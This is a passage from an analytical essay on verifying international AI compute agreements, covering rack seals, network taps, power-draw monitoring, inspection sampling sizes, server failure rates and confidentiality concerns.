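More basically, someone who wants to use plutonium in a weapon has to take it out of its container and then spend weeks converting it. An operator can break a rule about AI training without moving any chips, and the violation starts as soon as the program does. An intact enclosure shows that the hardware is unchanged, but not what it computed.

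The comparison with nuclear stores works better for some rules than for others. If chips must stay in a particular country or building, an intact enclosure with the right chips inside is direct evidence of compliance. It is also strong evidence if the racks must stay switched off. A rack without power produces no heat, needs no repairs and receives no software, so it is much like a container in a nuclear store. Inspectors could seal its power connection as well as its doors. If both seals were intact, they would know the chips had done no work, provided nobody had defeated the seals. The IAEA monitored North Korea's reactor in a similar way during the shutdown of 1994 to 2002.

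Some rules about use also depend on the hardware. Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else, enough to carry text to and from users but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. They thought this needed only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors could verify the wiring once, enclose the group and seal the slow connection. An intact enclosure at the next visit would be evidence that the group could not have taken part efficiently in a larger training run, but inspectors would still not know what the 128 chips had done among themselves.

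### Finding out what the racks computed

For other rules, inspectors need evidence from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that read the data passing through a cable, on every wire that carries information between a group of computers and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the data were different. An auditor can later ask the operator for the original data, and a secure facility can check it against the hash without showing the data to the auditor.

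The taps provide a complete record only if no data bypass them, so MIRI designed its enclosure to prevent this. It accepted that perfect isolation was too expensive and tried to limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years. Like the significant quantity, this limit defines how large a leak inspectors must be able to prevent or detect. It is less settled than the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, which rests on decades of weapons knowledge, because a smaller model or better compression would make the same leak more useful.

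Inspectors could also measure the chips' electricity use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip, while it was idle, training a model or running one for users. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and running a model, so that any unfamiliar activity would raise an alarm. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the method detected all 188 episodes, typically after 3 seconds.

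It also raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, a data centre monitoring 1,000 chips separately would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods or across many chips before asking the operator for an explanation.

Kimpson's method, like a seal, depends on an accurate baseline, in this case a recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip is idle, which makes the mistake obvious. If the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor may treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would need to control the chip while they made the recording, just as they need to measure plutonium before they seal the container.

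### Operators' objections

An operator's most serious objection is likely to be confidentiality. Its models and data may be worth more than the racks, and even a list of the chips and cables would interest competitors. The list could also help an enemy choose targets, which is one of the fears behind Iran's refusal to disclose where its uranium is.

Researchers have tried to give inspectors what they need without revealing what operators want to hide. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In the MIRI working paper on near-term verification, confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. Existing chips offer some help. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes processors that keep a model encrypted in use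 and release the key only after the system has proved it is running the expected software. Nvidia's confidential containers do not protect against faults in the application or secure networks and storage outside the protected hardware.

These methods protect models and data better than they protect the baseline, because an inspector who counts the chips learns the total. To limit the damage, the parties could share the count only with the inspecting body and tell other states only whether it matches the declaration. Baker and colleagues warned that verification without adequate limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They recommended that states vet monitoring devices thoroughly and restrict what the devices can do.

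The cost of downtime is easier to estimate. If a $4 million rack lasts four years, each hour of downtime costs the operator about $114 in hardware, so a 7.5-hour check of a single rack costs less than $900. If the check stops a training run across the whole data centre, all 1,390 racks are idle, which costs about $160,000 an hour at the same rate, before electricity or lost business. Inspectors could avoid most of this cost by checking racks before they enter service or when a repair has already stopped them.

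Operators could also install spare chips, so that they would not have to open the enclosure as soon as a chip failed. Petrie and Aarne thought this would be simpler in racks such as the NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

An operator might also worry about losing warranty coverage if inspectors open servers or install their own devices. An enclosure around the rack leaves the servers unmodified, so it should cause fewer warranty problems than a sensor inside a tray. It could still affect cooling, and the manufacturer might blame it for an overheated chip. The parties would have to settle this with the manufacturer before the first inspection. For example, the manufacturer's technicians could approve the airflow and open the trays while the inspectors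 watch.

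## How many racks to open again

Suppose inspectors have examined and sealed 1,000 racks in a data centre and return 90 days later. To break the agreement, the operator would have to alter at least 20 of them, for example by adding a network link that bypasses the taps. These numbers are illustrative, since no agreement has set them.

An altered rack counts as a defect, so the sample-size formula from nuclear stores applies, with N = 1,000 racks and D = 20 altered racks. Inspectors have to re-examine 109 racks for a 0.9 probability of finding at least one altered rack, 35 for a probability of 0.5, and 12 for 0.2. At the earlier rough estimate of 7.5 hours per rack, 109 racks take 818 hours, or 102 person-days, and 12 racks take 90 hours.

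If every seal is intact and the seals have a 0.875 probability of revealing tampering, reopening 12 racks is enough. But technicians have to open racks to repair broken servers.

### When technicians open racks between visits

Suppose technicians have opened 150 racks since the last visit with no inspector present. Inspectors can no longer rely on the baseline for those racks, so they treat them as a separate stratum and sample it at the 0.9 level, which takes 17 racks. They sample the other 850 at the 0.2 level, which takes 10, for a total of 27. D stays at 20 in both strata because all the altered racks could be in either one.

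If technicians have opened 600 racks, inspectors need to examine 66 of those and 5 of the other 400, or 71 in all. The seals then save 38 examinations instead of 82.

As with the nuclear bays, an operator could split the alterations. If 10 of the altered racks are among the 150 that technicians opened and 10 are among the 850 with apparently intact seals, the probability that the 27 examinations include at least one altered rack is only about 0.73. To reach 0.9 overall, the seals on the 850 racks must reveal tampering with a probability of at least 0.63, or 0.87 if all 20 altered racks are among the 850. (Exact calculation changes 0.73 to 0.74 and 0.63 to 0.61.) These figures hardly depend on how many racks technicians open, because inspectors always sample about 11 per cent of the opened racks and 1 per cent of the others.

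### How often AI servers fail

Operators of large clusters publish how often training runs stop, which differs from how often somebody opens a rack. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They attributed 78 per cent of these to hardware.

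If each of the 18 trays in an NVL72 rack counts as one server, Meta's rate gives 3.7 interruptions per rack in 90 days, and 976 of the 1,000 racks would have at least one. If each interruption led to an opening, inspectors would have to re-examine 108 racks and the seals would be useless.

Many interruptions need no repair. At Meta, rebooting servers usually cleared faults in the operating system's kernel. *Leto* (2026) describes memory errors that end a process but leave the chip usable, and cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent of failures. If restarting processes resolved the same share of Meta's interruptions and all the others required opening a rack, technicians would open 634 racks in 90 days. That figure is probably too high, because a reboot or reset would clear some of the remaining interruptions.

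Counting the servers that operators remove from a job is no better. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 GPUs, operators also remove servers that have slowed down or that they only suspect are faulty. Inspectors need the maintenance records, or the opening times recorded by active seals.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports second-hand that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. This figure is closer to a rate of physical repairs. The table treats it as a share of servers and, except in one row, assumes that half of the failures required an opening.

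| Basis for the opening rate | Trays that need opening each month | Racks opened in 90 days | Racks to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption above | 0.3 per cent | 150 | 27 |
| IBM's lower rate, half needing an opening | 1 per cent | 419 | 53 |
| Meta's interruptions, less the 73 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 634 | 74 |
| IBM's higher rate, half needing an opening | 2.5 per cent | 745 | 85 |
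| IBM's higher rate, all needing an opening | 5 per cent | 937 | 103 |
| No seals | Not applicable | Not applicable | 109 |

The assumed 150 openings therefore look optimistic, and 400 to 750 is more plausible. The saving falls from three-quarters of the examinations to between a fifth and a half. The estimate also depends on how many chips count as a server. With eight instead of four, a rack holds the equivalent of nine servers, and Meta's figure falls from 634 opened racks to 395, with 50 to re-examine.

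New equipment can fail much more often. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent as engineers dealt with recurring faults. If 2 per cent of trays failed each day, a rack of 18 trays would have a failure about every three days. Inspectors would do better to let the operator run new racks for some weeks before the baseline verification.

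Failures also tend to recur on the same machines. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) records one server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. In the BlueLM cluster, machines that had failed were more likely to fail again even after repair, so the operator excluded them before large training runs.

Grouping the trays that fail most often could help inspectors a great deal. Suppose that 1 per cent of trays need opening each month, or about 540 repairs in 90 days, and that 5 per cent of the trays cause 80 per cent of the repairs. If these 900 trays are scattered at random, technicians open about 366 racks. If the operator puts them all in 50 racks, technicians open those 50 and about 102 others. The total of 152 is close to the assumed 150, so the sample falls back to 27.

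The operator can't do this on the first day, however. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) note in their paper on *AIReSim*, a simulator for planning AI clusters, that nobody can identify the unreliable servers in advance. The operator would have to wait for servers to fail, then move the unreliable ones either before inspectors sealed the racks or while inspectors watched.

### Repairs that keep the racks under seal

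Operators can avoid some openings by repairing servers with software. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a sequence in which software tests a failed server and tries to fix it, and a technician takes over only if that doesn't work. Their illustrative times are 30 minutes for the automatic repair and three days for the manual one. An agreement could require the operator to try the automatic repair before breaking a seal. Either kind of repair can return a server to work without fixing the fault, and a technician may then open the same rack twice.

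For the remaining repairs, the table compares labour over 90 days, assuming that 1 per cent of trays need opening each month. It adds 3 minutes per rack to check the seal, as in the nuclear store.

| Arrangement | Racks to re-examine | Hours of re-examination | Other hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seals | 109 | 818 | 0 | 818 |
| Seals, with nobody watching repairs | 53 | 398 | 50 for seals | 448 |
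| An inspector watches each repair for an hour | 12 | 90 | 50 for seals, 540 for watching | 680 |
| Cameras record each repair and inspectors spend 10 minutes reviewing it | 26 | 195 | 50 for seals, 90 for review | 335 |
| Spare racks, so that nobody opens any | 12 | 90 | 50 for seals | 140 |

#### Watching the repairs

Witnessing a repair preserves continuity of knowledge better than any device. The inspector checks the seal, watches the technician replace the tray, examines the new tray and attaches a new seal. The rack then stays in the sealed stratum. But watching saves time only if each repair takes less than about 34 minutes of the inspector's time, because most repaired racks would never have been sampled.

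Keeping inspectors on site permanently would take even more inspector time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls this continuous monitoring, which is meant to catch violations such as tampering with hardware. Having one inspector on duty around the clock takes 2,160 hours in 90 days, more than two and a half times the work of re-examining 109 racks. The parties to an agreement might still want this for other reasons, such as detecting a violation the same day.

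Inspectors could wait and travel less by visiting once a week, if the operator saved its repairs for that day. A failed tray would then stand idle for an extra three and a half days on average, which would cost about $530 at the hourly rate estimated earlier for an idle rack. At six repairs a day, about 21 of the 18,000 trays (0.1 per cent) would be waiting at any time. For comparison, *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that in a production cluster of 2,880 GPUs, an average of 3.83 per cent of eight-GPU servers were faulty at any time.

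*SIGMA* (2025) reports that, on a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips, the outside supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time. Once replacements were available, a server could return to service in as little as five hours. A rule that also made the operator wait for an inspector would add the least delay if the inspector and the supplier came on the same day.

#### Cameras and sealed spare parts

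A camera can watch all the repairs, but its evidence is weaker. The table assumes a 0.75 probability that cameras would reveal an alteration during a repair. The opened racks then need a verification level of only 0.6, which cuts their sample from 46 to 19. If the probability is 0.5, the sample is 33 and the camera saves about as much time as the review takes.

A technician's body can hide their hands from the camera, and the camera can't show whether the new tray was altered before it arrived. To address the second problem, inspectors could examine spare trays in advance and keep them in a sealed cabinet. The technician would take one out on camera and put the failed tray into another sealed container. But examining 540 spare trays for 20 minutes each would take 180 hours, raising the total with cameras from 335 hours to 515, more than the 448 hours needed without cameras. Inspectors could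 instead examine a sample of the spares, since an operator would have to alter many of them to be likely to get 20 into use.

#### Spare racks

In the last row of the table, the operator leaves failed trays where they are and switches work to spare racks that inspectors have already sealed. This takes by far the least labour. But if 1 per cent of trays fail each month and nobody repairs them, about 11 per cent are out of use after a year. Making up for that would take 128 extra racks, which cost $512 million, more than any saving in inspectors' time could justify.

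But an operator may need much of the spare capacity anyway. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from one large system to project that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent more equipment to cover GPU failures. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe jobs that start with a few extra servers, such as 16 for a job that needs 4,096, so that a failed server can be replaced without restarting the whole job. Sealing the spares on the day the operator installs them takes little work and avoids a separate inspection later.

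#### The size of the sealed unit

The steel enclosure that MIRI designed holds eight racks, or 144 trays. If 1 per cent of trays fail each month, about 99 in 100 such enclosures would be opened at least once in 90 days. The seals on their doors would therefore save inspectors almost no work, however well the enclosure blocks hidden signals. A large enclosure can reduce inspections only if the equipment inside hardly ever fails or if a second seal protects each rack.

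Sealing each tray has the opposite effect. Technicians would open about 535 of the 18,000 trays, and each repair would put one tray in doubt instead of 18. If an operator needs to alter only one tray in each of 20 racks, D is still 20, and inspectors have to open 253 trays. With rack seals, they would have to open all 954 trays in 53 racks. Opening fewer trays would save 234 hours of work, but checking 18,000 tray seals by hand would take 900 hours, so the method needs seals that inspectors can read electronically. Inspectors would still have to examine the cables and other shared parts of the 53 racks.

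Inspectors can also save time by opening only some of the trays in each rack they select. The IAEA calls this two-stage sampling and uses it for items in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. If a violation has to affect at least half of a rack's 18 trays, a sample of 4 has a 0.96 probability of including an altered tray. The examination then takes under 3 hours instead of 7.5. If altering a single tray is enough for a violation, inspectors have to open all 18.

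### How an agreement determines D

Inspectors can divide the amount of computing that would break the agreement by the most that one altered rack could contribute before the next visit, just as they divide the significant quantity by the contents of a container in a nuclear store.

Suppose an agreement bans secret training runs that use more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a rack of 72 chips can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. The sample for 1,000 racks depends on the limit as follows.

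| Operations that inspectors must detect within 90 days | D | Racks to examine at the 0.9 level, without seals |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 900 |
| 10²⁵ | 6 | 319 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 109 |
| 10²⁶ | 60 | 38 |

The 20 racks in the example therefore correspond to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the limit were ten times lower, D would fall to 2 and inspectors would need to examine 684 racks. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, the parties would have to lower the limit, and the sample would grow.

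These figures assume that the chips work at full speed the whole time. Real training runs fall well short of that. Pattabiraman and colleagues, for example, cite an average GPU utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. At 35 per cent, D would be 57 instead of 20, and inspectors would need to examine only 40 racks. But a state might run its secret project more efficiently, so inspectors should keep the smaller D.

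The type of alteration matters as much as the limit. If a hidden link lets a whole rack join a secret run, each altered rack contributes 72 chips. If the operator can hide only 8 extra chips in each rack, it must alter 180 racks for the same computing power, and 13 examinations would be enough. If one altered switch frees a group of eight racks, the operator needs only three groups, and inspectors would have to check more than half the data centre. They should use the smallest D among the alterations they consider plausible.

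### Earlier proposals for sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of this calculation. Each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each one, they would compare the serial number with the operator's list, read the records and look for physical tampering. If a chip had taken part in a prohibited run, its records would be evidence of it.

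Shavit's formula for the number of chips to sample in each period is

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − share × r)] × (period between inspections / length of the run)

p is the required detection probability. The share is the fraction of the owner's chips that the run must use, which does the same job as D/N. r is the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one record during the period, about 0.95 if it saves one every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days. The last factor allows for the fact that a long run is exposed to several inspections. An owner who uses fewer chips for longer gains little, because inspectors have more chances to sample each of them.

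Shavit calculated that catching a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would require 60 chip inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, would require 24,300. He estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would require 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA's 280.

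The calculation ignores seals and assumes the chip's own records are genuine. It also guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because records from before a run crosses the limit are not proof of a violation. A seal can reveal tampering before any prohibited training takes place.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested a similar check, in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers and the operator gives access to them. It recommended short notice and random timing, which also matter for racks because an operator who knows the date can undo an alteration before inspectors arrive. It proposed video surveillance as a second way to detect tampering.

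Later work made D harder to choose. Baker and colleagues limited their analysis to uses of thousands of chips for several months. The example's 20 racks hold 1,440 chips, near the lower end of that range. But Scher and Thiergart warned that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together. A site of that size has about 70 racks, so an agreement that exempted it would leave uninspected more than three times the 20 racks that matter in the example.

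Inspectors therefore have to sample all the sites as one stock. Suppose the 1,000 racks are spread evenly over four sites and the operator alters five at each. If inspectors examine 28 racks at every site, they still have about a 0.9 chance of finding at least one altered rack. If they visit a single site and examine 28 there, the chance falls to 0.45. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspections labour-intensive, and each extra site adds a journey even if the number of racks to examine stays the same.
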